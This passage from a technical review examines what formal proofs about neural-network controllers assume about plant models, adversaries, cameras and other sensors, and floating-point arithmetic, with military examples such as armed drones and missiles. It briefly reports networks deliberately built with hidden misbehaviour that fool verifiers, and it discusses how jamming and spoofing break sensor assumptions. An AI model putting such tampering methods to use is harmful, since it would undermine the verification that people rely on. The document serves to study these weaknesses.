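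CORA settled 21 of the 23 cases it reported, counting the reduced cart problem, with 14 proved and violations found in seven. None of the competition's networks has more than a thousand neurons. The four tools' verdicts were essentially the same as in 2025, although some tools were faster.

An analyst can look for a region that the vehicle can never leave once inside, and prove this with a single check over the whole region instead of following the sets step by step. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark of this type, with nine control tasks whose plant equations are built into the network being verified. Such a proof holds for any length of time, but it still depends on the equations and on the vehicle starting inside the region.

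### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to prove that an early version of ACAS Xu prevents collisions over its entire operating range. They rounded the aircraft's state to a grid before each decision instead of bounding the networks' outputs. Each network then gives only one output per grid cell, which a computer can find by running the network once.

They also worked backwards from all possible near collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 small sets. For each set, they used the equations to find the states from which it could have arisen one second earlier. They kept only the states in which the networks would have given the command that led there, then repeated the step. If every backward path eventually has no states left, no encounter can end in a near collision. If a path reaches beyond 60,760 feet, it describes an encounter that begins outside the system's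 range and ends in a near collision.

The search found such encounters in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft, which begins to turn as soon as the intruder comes into range but cannot get clear. In another, the intruder is behind and the aircraft is already moving out of its path, but ACAS Xu turns it back into danger. In a third, a few seconds before the near collision, the intruder's bearing jumps from −π to π and the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right one. Bak and Tran consider that jump a likely cause of the failure.

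The standard benchmark checks only single outputs, so even if the system had passed every check, it could still have failed in these ways and steered an aircraft into an intruder's path.

Simulation would probably have missed many of the failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters at level altitude and averaged about 17 near collisions per batch. When the aircraft's vertical separation was changing, the average fell to 0.07. In the level encounters, the fastest own aircraft in a near collision flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a case at 882.

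Bak and Tran did obtain a proof for a smaller range. With the aircraft's own speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the computer checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no near collision. The proof covers the system with rounding, so anyone relying on it would have to install the rounding step in the aircraft. It also checks positions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot danger zone between checks, since that takes 0.42 seconds. Bak and Tran note that standard methods can extend the analysis to continuous time.

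The intruder in this study always flies straight at a constant speed. Real intruders can fly this way, so a system that fails against this one is unsafe. But real intruders can also turn, so a proof that relies on this assumption doesn't establish that the system is safe.

### The enemy as part of the environment

In a closed-loop proof, other people are part of the environment, and the analyst must limit what they can do. Much can depend on such a limit, as in one competition problem based on VerticalCAS. The aircraft is about 130 feet above an intruder and descending at 22.5 feet per second, and it must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. After most advisories to climb or stop descending, the pilot may accelerate upwards at between a quarter and a third of the acceleration due to gravity.

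CORA and CROWN-Reach both prove that the aircraft stays clear if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but both find a violation if the pilot always makes the worst choice. For example, suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder and the network advises a climb at once. The middle acceleration keeps the aircraft at least 102 feet away, but a quarter of g, which is weaker by about 1.3 feet per second squared, lets it come within 98 feet after three seconds, which is a violation.

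That pilot is trying to avoid a collision, whereas a weapon's target gains by breaking any limit that the designers assumed for its movement. Suppose a missile predicts an aircraft's position two seconds ahead by assuming constant velocity. If the aircraft's acceleration never exceeds a, the prediction is wrong by at most ½at², where t is two seconds. This is 59 metres for a limit of 3 g and 177 metres for 9 g. A guarantee that requires an error below 60 metres therefore holds if the target stays within 3 g, but not if it can reach 9 g.

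A designer can choose the limit from data or from physics. The data might be 1,000 recorded flights in which 99% of targets stayed below 3 g. A 3 g limit keeps the set of possible positions small enough for a computer to finish the proof. But the 99% holds for future flights only if they resemble the recorded ones, a condition that Li and colleagues call "no distribution shift". The recorded pilots had no reason yet to evade this weapon, and an enemy who learns that hard turns defeat the missile will make more of them.

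A physical limit, such as the greatest acceleration the aircraft's structure can survive, does not depend on the pilot's habits. But tripling the limit triples the possible error and increases the area the target might occupy ninefold, so the proof may fail or succeed only for a much weaker property. The enemy could also make the limit too low by fielding a different aircraft. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot to lose consciousness and may turn harder than any crewed aircraft in the designer's records.

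Civil aviation can make more use of data because other pilots also want to avoid a collision. In simulations of ACAS Xu that used real manoeuvres and included sensor errors, the estimated probability of a near collision was about 1 in 10,000. Bak and Tran point out that no collision avoidance system can be safe in every case if the intruder is faster and actively tries to collide.

Because of the same asymmetry, it may be false, and so impossible to prove, that a weapon always reaches its target against an unrestricted enemy, or that a vehicle it is tracking never drives up beside a school bus. Designers can more easily prove properties that do not depend on the enemy's movements, such as that the weapon stays inside a permitted area or above a minimum altitude. Even these properties require the weapon to know its own position, and an enemy can jam or falsify satellite navigation.

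Cordeiro and colleagues argue that specifications should cover only inputs that a network will meet in normal operation, because they see no reason to require any particular behaviour on other inputs. This makes sense for a benchmark, but in war an opponent has a reason to create abnormal inputs, and people near the target still need protection when that happens.

### What the X-62A flights showed

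The best public evidence about learned controllers in a combat aircraft comes from the X-62A, also called VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft and accept commands from AI. After its early AI flights, the programme manager reported "some differences compared to simulation-based results" but no major issues (DARPA, 2023). Searches of the open literature found no measurement of those differences. The engineers who repaired the truck controller had measured such a difference and could design for it. Without a comparable figure for the X-62A, outsiders cannot judge whether a proof about the aircraft would use a large enough disturbance limit.

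The flight tests at Edwards Air Force Base provide some indirect evidence. The base reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, though many of those changes may have added functions rather than corrected mismatches with the simulation. The flights led to dogfights with crewed F-16s, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI but never had to during the dogfights. A controller trained largely in simulation can evidently fly a real fighter close to another aircraft. But the flights involved trained crews and an agreed test plan, so they provide little evidence of how the controller would perform against an enemy trying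 to exploit it.

A test pilot similarly criticized VISTA in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) for lacking real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. The point about sensors is now out of date. *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that the AI performed 27 intercepts over eight flights using live data from an infrared sensor. Lockheed Martin also announced in February 2026 that an AI system for evading missiles had transferred from simulation to the aircraft, but successful transfer does not show how much the simulation differed from the aircraft.

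Engineers can build a plant model from an aircraft's flight data. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) develops a safety program using simplified equations of flight, then tests it in simulation on a more detailed model of the X-62A. The detailed model includes time delays and separate equations for different flight conditions, all derived from flight data. In the simulation, a neural network flies the aircraft, and the safety program keeps it clear of another aircraft. This is a useful check on the simplified equations, but the detailed model is proprietary, so outsiders cannot examine its accuracy.

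A related safety program has since flown. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes Guardrails, which limits what a pilot or an AI can make the aircraft do. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. While that path stays well within the limits, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the program blends in more of the backup manoeuvre until it fully replaces the pilot's commands.

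The guarantee therefore makes no assumption about the pilot's intentions. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, pilots deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, acceleration and permitted area, and Guardrails kept the aircraft within every limit. The commands came from human pilots rather than a learned controller, but the theory applies equally to any source of commands.

The theorem still depends on the plant model, whose equations have no term for wind or modelling error. It also assumes that the backup manoeuvre keeps the aircraft safe once the aircraft has reached a known set of safe states. The successful flights suggest that the margins were large enough on those days. But if the 14 scenarios were independent and equally difficult, a system that failed 19% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing them all.

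## What does a proof assume about cameras and other sensors?

A proof about a vehicle that steers by camera assumes that a simplified model of the camera behaves like the real one. Engineers call this a sensor model, and it describes how the true state of the world becomes the data that the network receives. The drone approaching the hospital had a very simple sensor model, in which its distance estimate is never wrong by more than 5 metres.

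### Why images are harder than measurements

An analyst can write down ranges for the five numbers that ACAS Xu receives, but not for the pixels of an image. Even a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions, and nearly all of them are noise.

A camera's pixels are hard to compute from physics. Light leaves the sun or a lamp, bounces off surfaces, crosses dust and haze, passes through a lens that may be wet or scratched, and reaches a chip that adds its own noise. Computing the pixels would require knowing the shape and material of everything in view, every light source and the condition of the lens.

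*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) models the camera as a function s(x, e), where x is the vehicle's state and e is its surroundings, such as lighting and road surface. In a real system, engineers may not know everything that belongs in e, and they do not know exactly how e changes the image. The paper concludes that "it does not make sense to prove anything mathematically about s". *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) likewise finds no established method for modelling the range of real images. Researchers therefore replace the camera with something simpler, which always leaves something out.

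### Geometry and generated images

The oldest replacement for a real camera in a proof is a geometric model. In a pinhole camera, the simplest model in *Snapshot of Algebraic Vision* (2022), a point at (x, y, z) appears in the image at (x/z, y/z), where z is its distance in front of the camera. A building 20 metres wide therefore spans 0.5 units of the image from 40 metres away and 0.4 units from 50 metres. If the true width is known, the distance can be calculated from the width in the image.

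The formula determines where a corner of the building appears, but not how bright it is or whether smoke hides it. An analyst can add a full three-dimensional scene, but the proof then applies only to that scene, and no longer applies if somebody parks a truck in view. Păsăreanu and colleagues criticize an earlier proof about a camera-guided vehicle for covering only one scene and one camera model.

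A second replacement is a neural network that generates the images. Katz, Corso and colleagues trained one to imitate a camera on the wing of a small aircraft in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading and two random numbers, which account for details such as the position of the painted dashes. They connected this generator to the steering network to form a single network with four inputs, which existing verifiers can handle. They then proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves close to the centre within a few seconds.

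The proof covers every image the generator can produce, and no others. The 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and showed a 200-metre stretch of one runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists further simplifications. The images were reduced from 200-by-360 colour to 8-by-16 greyscale, which cut each one from 216,000 numbers to 128. A smaller network then replaced the original generator because it was easier for verifiers to analyse.

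Katz and colleagues also measured how closely the generator could reproduce each training image. This is a useful check on the generator, but it cannot reveal what the training images lack. If none of them shows snow, even a perfect score does not measure how well the generator can reproduce a snow-covered runway.

### A table of measured errors

Other researchers model the camera and network together, as one step from the true state to the estimated state, without modelling the pixels. Their main example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet takes a colour picture of the taxiway and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its heading in degrees.

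Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images from their industry partner and counted its mistakes. The results for heading, where "straight" means within about 12 degrees of the centreline's direction, were:

| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
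| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

This table and a similar one for position replace the camera and network. When the modelled aircraft points straight ahead, the model draws an estimate at random with the probabilities in the first row. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway. The method is fast because the table's size depends on the number of possible estimates, not on the size of the network.

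Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the mix of images stays the same over time and that the 11,108 images are independent samples from that mix. The model also draws each new estimate independently of earlier mistakes. If a network errs on 10% of images and its errors are independent, the chance of five errors in a row is 1 in 100,000. But if the errors come from mud that covers the lens on one run in ten, the chance is close to 1 in 10.

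The 0% in the table is also uncertain. If the images are independent, finding no left-right confusions in 2,101 of them shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.14%. At ten images a second, this could still mean about one such mistake every 70 seconds.

### Computing which estimates are safe

For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues also asked which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe, whatever camera and network produced them. The industry partner supplied two properties: the aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centreline, and must never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

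In the coarsest version of the model, the taxiway has left, centre and right bands, and the heading can be left, straight or right. This allows nine possible estimates. The controller responds to each by going straight, turning left or turning right. An algorithm then finds the safe sequences:

1. It combines the models of the controller and the aircraft, and marks every state that breaks a property as an error.
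2. It works backwards and also marks any state from which an error follows before another estimate can prevent it.
3. It merges states that the estimates alone cannot distinguish. If one of them is an error, the merged state counts as an error.
4. It permits any sequence that the modelled system can never produce, since there is no reason to forbid it.
5. It deletes the errors and every step that leads to them. The remaining diagram accepts only safe sequences.

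The result is called the weakest assumption because it rules out only what would be unsafe. When the combined model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states, the assumption has only 7. With 101 bands across the taxiway instead of three, the combined model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, which took 82 seconds to compute.

Suppose the aircraft is in the centre and pointing straight, but the network places it in the left band. The controller turns right, which takes the aircraft into the right band, pointing right. The next estimate must cause a left turn, and three of the nine possible estimates do. One of these three is "right band, pointing straight", which is wrong about the heading but produces the correct turn. The other six would take the aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far.

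The seven-state diagram can be used to check estimates without access to the true position because the modelled aircraft starts in a known place and each command moves it in a fixed way, so the sequence of commands determines where it is. On a real taxiway, a gust or a slippery patch could move the aircraft differently, and the estimates would then be checked against the wrong position. This assumption about the sensor therefore also depends on the plant model.

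Completing the proof would require showing that TaxiNet and its camera always produce a permitted sequence. Păsăreanu and colleagues judged this infeasible because the network and camera are so complex, and the measured errors suggest a more basic obstacle. With three bands, the network recognised the centre band in 96.2% of cases, the right band in 60.2% and the left band in only 31.9%, mistaking the left band for the centre the rest of the time. A network that makes such errors will sometimes break the assumption, so no verifier could prove that it never does.

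The team used these error rates to calculate how often a program that enforces the assumption would have to intervene. They confirmed with a model checker that the aircraft with this program never violates either safety property. But the probability of breaking the assumption tends to 1 as the run gets longer, though much more slowly for a more accurate network.

Some trend like this is inevitable, because even a tiny chance of failure at each step adds up over a long enough run, but how fast it adds up matters more. Multiplying out the published rates gives a probability of failure of about 8% after two estimates, 50% after ten and 75% after twenty. A taxiing aircraft can stop each time and wait for help, which is safe but not very useful. A missile in flight can't stop, so its designers would need some other safe response.

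### Separate tables for light and dark

An average error rate can conceal a condition in which the network is nearly useless. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They built an error table for each and calculated the chance of straying too far from the centreline over two periods of 20 steps:

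| First period | Second period | Worst-case probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed | Mixed | 30.7% |

These figures assume at least a 90% chance that the aircraft starts centred and straight. The last row uses a single table for all the images, as if the lighting were chosen again at every step. A reviewer who saw only the 30.7% figure would greatly overestimate the danger by day and underestimate it in the dark.

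The order of conditions may be unknown in advance, so Watson and colleagues also derive a bound for any order. Suppose that whenever the aircraft's likely position meets some requirement at the start of a period, the probability of an error in that period is at most ε and the likely position still meets the requirement at the end. If the requirement is met at the start of the first period, the probability of an error over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For example, a 5% limit for each period gives a limit of about 40% over ten periods.

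The same approach works for other sensors, such as lidar, which measures distances with laser light. For a simulated model car guided by lidar, the conditions were types of track, and the worst-case probability of failure was 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns. Whatever the sensor, an expert must list the conditions and collect data for each. If nobody recorded images through battlefield smoke, no table covers it, and using the "dark" table instead would be a guess.

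### Testing an old proof in a new place

A manufacturer may have error rates from one location, but a customer may want to operate in another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check whether the original guarantee still applies in the new location. The munitions directorate of the Air Force Research Laboratory helped fund the work.

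The method first puts a confidence interval around each measured error rate. It then calculates the chance of success if every rate takes the worst value in its interval. Finally, it uses fresh data from the new place to estimate the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. The result combines a minimum success rate with a level of confidence in it, such as "we are 70% confident that the system succeeds at least 69% of the time".

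In one test, a simulated agent walked to a point whose position it could estimate only roughly. Researchers divided the area into 576 squares and collected 200 estimates in each. From the farthest starting point, the guaranteed chance of success was 69%. With new data from the same environment, the confidence that the model still applied was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments where the estimates had a constant offset, that confidence fell to zero, and the agent's actual success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%.

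The first test shows that the method detects large changes. Peper and colleagues left out smaller offsets because they couldn't clearly classify those environments as changed or unchanged, yet small changes are the ones a user is most likely to overlook. In a second test, which did use images, a network located a toy car on a hill. The resulting guarantees of 99.9% were for two starting points where the car was already moving fast towards its goal.

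The reported confidence is also a median across the squares, so the model could fit badly in almost half of them. For the armed drone, the squares next to the hospital matter far more than the rest. The paper's theorem covers a stricter version that uses the worst square, but the team found this too sensitive to squares with little data. Both versions need recordings from the new place, labeled with the true positions. An army can collect these on a training range but could hardly do so over enemy territory.

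### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a stated bound on how far a perception system's estimates may differ from the true values in given conditions. The drone's 5-metre limit is a contract with the same bound everywhere. More realistic contracts let the bound vary, for instance by allowing larger errors at longer distances. A contract is useful only if the real system's estimates stay within the bound, which researchers call conformance, and the vehicle is safe with any estimates within the bound.

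The two requirements are hard to meet together, since a loose bound is easy to conform to but may permit a crash. Hsieh and colleagues started with safety. For a lane-keeping car, they used data to find the network's typical estimate in each position, then calculated the widest spread around it that would still keep the car safe. They then measured, rather than proved, how often the real network stayed within that spread. It did so more than 90% of the time in some conditions, but the match was poor in others.

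Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, start from the data instead. They measure the errors, fit a bound around most of them and calculate where the vehicle could go. If it could leave the safe region, their program excludes the conditions with the largest errors and tries again. The output includes a map of the conditions in which the proof holds.

A test of this method simulated an aircraft landing by camera from 2.3 kilometres out, with varying daylight and sun angle. After 12 rounds, the program had a proof for part of the range of conditions. The map showed that a certain sun angle was harmless in dim light but caused failures in normal daylight, because glare hid the runway markings. The aircraft stayed within its limits in all 30 simulated landings under the accepted conditions, but exceeded them in eight of ten landings under the rejected conditions.

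The proof applies only if every estimate stays within the bound, but the team aimed for 90%. They needed about 34,500 samples to be 99.9% confident that the true share was at most one percentage point below the measured share. They used 40,000, of which 92.4% were within the bound. In the 30 safe landings, 98.6% of the estimates were within it, which leaves about 14 per landing that were not. Because the theorem's condition failed in these landings, their safety is evidence from simulation and does not follow from the proof.

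In a second case, a drone flew through gates in fog and poor light, and the target was only 70%. The drone succeeded in all 20 simulated flights under accepted conditions and failed in 19 of 20 outside them. Maps like these could be very useful to a commander, who can check the weather more easily than a neural network's error. But the percentages assume no distribution shift, and an enemy can cause one by moving when low sun blinds the system.

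### Using a contract to correct errors

A contract gives the possible estimates for each true state, but a vehicle in operation has only the estimate. The program in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore applies the contract in reverse. It finds all the true states that could have produced the current estimate and passes the most dangerous one to the controller.

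Suppose the armed drone estimates that the hospital is 45 metres away, but past errors show that the true distance could be from 35 to 50 metres. The drone brakes at 40 metres, so without the correction it would fly on. With the correction, the controller receives 35 metres and brakes at once. The drone stays safe if the true distance always lies in the calculated range and if an action that is safe in the most dangerous state is also safe in the other possible states.

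Miao and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that uses standard vehicle and lane detection networks to follow another car. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the networks, it was safe only in the nine with clear skies, and it crashed or left its lane in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the journeys by an average of 2.8%.

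The other 12 failed because the true state lay outside the calculated range. The team had learned the ranges from 5,000 examples, collected over three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather. On new data, the ranges contained the true state 91.2% of the time, an improvement over uncorrected perception, but the safety theorem requires 100%. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that any method that learns the ranges from data has the same problem.

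### Infrared, radar and navigation sensors

All of these studies concern cameras or lidar. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention radar and satellite positioning but leave them out of their model. The same reasoning applies to military sensors, although the examples below use basic physics and invented numbers, not published proofs.

An infrared seeker needs a target that looks warmer or colder than its background. A proof might assume a minimum difference of, say, 2 degrees. Sun-heated ground can reach the same apparent temperature as a vehicle, and smoke made to absorb infrared light can hide the difference. A proof might also assume that the strongest heat source in view is the target. A flare or a burning car breaks that assumption, and the seeker follows the wrong object even though the contrast is well above the minimum.

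Radar calculates distance by multiplying half the echo's delay by the speed of light. Ordinary smoke and darkness hardly affect it. Noise jamming breaks the assumption that the echo stands out from the background. A more sophisticated jammer records the radar's pulse and sends back a copy. If the copy arrives one microsecond after the true echo, the target appears 150 metres too far away. A contract that bounds the error at 10 metres assumes that the echo came from the target, which an accurate clock can't ensure.

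A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Its usual error bound covers imperfect clocks and atmospheric delays, but holds only if the signals are present and genuine. Jamming drowns out the signals, which the receiver can usually detect. False signals are more dangerous because they can make the receiver report a steady position, with normal quality readings, that is off by any distance the enemy chooses. A drone that relies on satellite navigation to stay out of a forbidden area could then enter it while its onboard calculations place it outside.

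Inertial units measure acceleration and rotation, which a computer adds up to track position. They need no outside signal, so an enemy cannot jam them, but the error in the tracked position grows over time. A constant error b in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.01 m/s², the position is wrong by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 kilometres after ten. A proof therefore has to assume limits on b and on the time since the last reliable position fix. Heat or vibration may push b past its assumed limit.

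Jamming can also cause a weapon to exceed that time limit. If a weapon normally corrects its inertial unit with satellite fixes every few seconds, a proof may allow for one minute without them, but a jammer could block them for ten minutes of the flight without affecting the inertial unit itself. False satellite signals can be worse, because the computer may use them to replace a correct inertial position with a wrong one.

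Several sensors protect a weapon only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If a camera and a laser rangefinder each fail on 1% of approaches, and the failures are independent, both fail on 1 approach in 10,000. If smoke causes all the failures and blocks both sensors, both fail on 1 approach in 100.

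## Does a proof survive the arithmetic of a real computer?

A proof about a normally trained network usually still holds under 32-bit rounding, but most verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, so their proofs don't guarantee this. A proof can fail if someone has tampered with the network, and it does not carry over to a copy converted to 8-bit numbers.

A verifier analyses a mathematical version of the network, called the verified model. The weapon's processor runs a compiled artifact, an executable program with its own number formats and libraries. Any difference in behaviour between the two is called the implementation gap. Its causes include rounding, compilers, libraries and faulty chips.

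### Rounding and the order of additions

Computers store most numbers in floating-point format, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits, and the 64-bit format keeps 53, or about sixteen. After every operation, the processor rounds the result to the nearest number that the format can hold.

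Rounding errors are usually tiny. Near 40, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.000004 apart. If the armed drone stores its distance to the hospital in metres, rounding a distance of about 40 metres changes it by at most about two millionths of a metre, which is negligible compared with a 6-metre margin.

The gaps widen as the numbers grow. Just above 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, the 32-bit format holds only even numbers. Adding 1 should give 16,777,217, but the processor has to choose between the even numbers on either side, and the standard rule for ties takes it back to 16,777,216. The sum

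2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

is therefore 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The order matters too. If the processor subtracts before it adds, it computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 and gets 1 in both formats.

A neuron adds hundreds of products, and a network's mathematical definition does not fix their order. A simple processor may add them one after another, while a graphics chip shares them among many small units and then combines the partial sums. There are more than 34 million ways to add just ten numbers two at a time. On some parallel hardware the order can change between runs, so the same weapon may compute slightly different scores from the same image. Small rounding errors can also build up over time, as they did in the clock of a Patriot air-defence battery in 1991.

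### Bounding the ideal network or the deployed one

Rounding affects the verifier's calculations as well as the network's. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum and CORA among the tools that treat both as exact. These include the winner of the 2026 verification competition and the tool behind several of the closed-loop proofs described earlier. The tools' results apply to the verified model, and someone still has to show that they hold for the program that runs.

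In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) showed that floating-point error in verification could be exploited systematically, and they found inputs that exposed two verifiers as unsound. In the same year, according to Murray, Zombori and colleagues produced networks with hidden misbehaviour that a complete verifier declared robust.

In 2025, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity distinguished between theoretical and practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the ideal network. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed program can produce, with whatever precision and order of operations the hardware uses. Theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, even for interval arithmetic, which might seem to guarantee both.

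Careful interval arithmetic rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up. If a running total lies in the range before an addition, the rounded total must lie in the new range afterwards. Repeating this argument at every step shows that the final range contains both the exact answer and the floating-point answer. But the argument applies only if the verifier performs the same steps as the weapon. Take the sum of 16,777,216, 1 and 1, whose exact value is 16,777,218:

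| Order | 32-bit result | Interval for this order |
|---|---|---|
| (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 to 16,777,220 |
| (1 + 1) + 16,777,216 | 16,777,218 | 16,777,218 only |

A verifier that adds the ones together before anything else gets an interval containing only one number, which is exactly right for the ideal network. A weapon that adds in the other order computes 16,777,216, which lies outside the interval. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) gives a 64-bit example that works the same way.

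The group then tested verifiers on networks designed to behave differently in different computing environments. Every verifier configuration missed some of this behaviour, so a network could satisfy its property in the verifier's environment and violate it in another. These results show that the tools are not practically sound, but they don't measure how often an ordinary network would go wrong. In February 2026, Szász reported that the group had built a verifier that handles differing orders and was preparing it for publication.

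A single bound covers the rounding error for every order of addition. When a 32-bit processor adds n numbers, the total is off by at most about (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their sizes. In the example this comes to 2, so every order must give a result between 16,777,216 and 16,777,220. The bound is simple to compute but pessimistic for long sums, because it assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and in the same direction.

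A designer can also avoid rounding. The 32-bit format holds every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly, so a sum of whole numbers that stays below this limit is the same in any order. *Spec2Weights* (2026) presents small networks whose 32-bit results provably equal the exact ones, whatever the order of addition. One of them has 9,481 parameters and plays noughts and crosses, and a check of all possible games found no losses. The guarantee holds only if the processor follows the standard rounding rules and does not replace extremely small numbers with zero, as some software does for speed.

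### How often ordinary networks go wrong

Murray measured how much rounding matters for networks that nobody had tampered with. The study used proofs based on a network's sensitivity. Let the margin m be the lead of the top class's score over a rival's. A number L, called a Lipschitz constant, limits how fast the margin can change, so moving the input by a distance ε lowers it by at most L·ε. If

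m > L·ε

for every rival, no input within that distance can change the label. The program that makes this check is a certifier, and its verdict on one image is a certificate. Since L has to cover the most sensitive part of the whole network, it overstates the danger almost everywhere else. One might hope that this caution would absorb the rounding errors.

Murray tested this with a formally verified certifier, built earlier with two colleagues, that calculates in exact fractions. Any false certificate therefore had to come from rounding in the network itself. The three networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Murray searched close to the boundaries between classes and stopped after finding 30 false certificates for each network. In each case, the certifier passed an image as robust, but the 32-bit network gave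 a different label to another image within the certified distance.

The distances ranged from about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. The standard test sizes for these networks are at least 70,000 times larger, from 0.141 to 0.3. Murray found no false certificates when searching from ordinary test images at the standard sizes. The search could have missed some, but the result is plausible because the rounding errors were very small and most images passed the check by a wide margin.

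The false certificates appeared only at distances below 10⁻¹⁴ in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic they appeared at distances of up to 0.009, which is much closer to the distances people care about.

Murray then altered the three networks to make their rounding errors much larger. The certifier's assessment of them hardly changed, but false certificates now appeared for ordinary test images at the standard sizes. The search refuted 24 of the 9,549 certificates for digits (0.25%), 204 of those for clothing (2.5%) and 370 of those for photographs (7.9%). The search was incomplete, so the true numbers may be higher. An accuracy test would not have exposed the changes either, since the altered digit network labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% for the original.

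### A separate allowance for rounding

Murray's remedy is to subtract a bound on rounding error from the margin. The certifier now requires

m − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

The certifier subtracts E₁ because the margin it computes at the original image may be too high. In exact arithmetic, moving to a nearby image lowers the margin by at most L·ε. The certifier also subtracts E₂ because the margin computed at that nearby image may be too low. Suppose the computed margin is 5, L·ε is 3 and each rounding error is at most 0.4. Subtracting L·ε and both errors leaves 1.2, so the image passes. If each error could be as large as 1.2, the result would be −0.4 and the certifier would not certify the image, even though its label might be safe.

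The method bounds the error one layer at a time. Each layer can magnify the error it receives by up to a limit that depends on its weights, and its own calculations add new error. The method also checks that no result exceeds the largest number the format can hold. Murray uses worst-case bounds for sums, so the bounds hold for any order of addition. A proof assistant has checked the theory but not the Python program that applies it.

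The new certifier rejected every false certificate in the study. It also rejected some images that the exact-arithmetic check had accepted, and the table shows these rejections for 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure the actual size of its errors, which allows tighter bounds.

| Task | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, with rounding bound | With measurements |
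|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss is modest except on the photographs. They have many more input values, so the numbers entering the network are larger in total, and the worst-case rounding error grows with them. The change to be tolerated is also smaller, so the allowance for rounding ends up about as large as the allowance for the change itself. Network size does not explain the larger loss, because the 62-class character network has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.16 percentage points. The photograph result is discouraging for weapons, since a camera or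 infrared seeker produces far more pixels than these 32-by-32 pictures.

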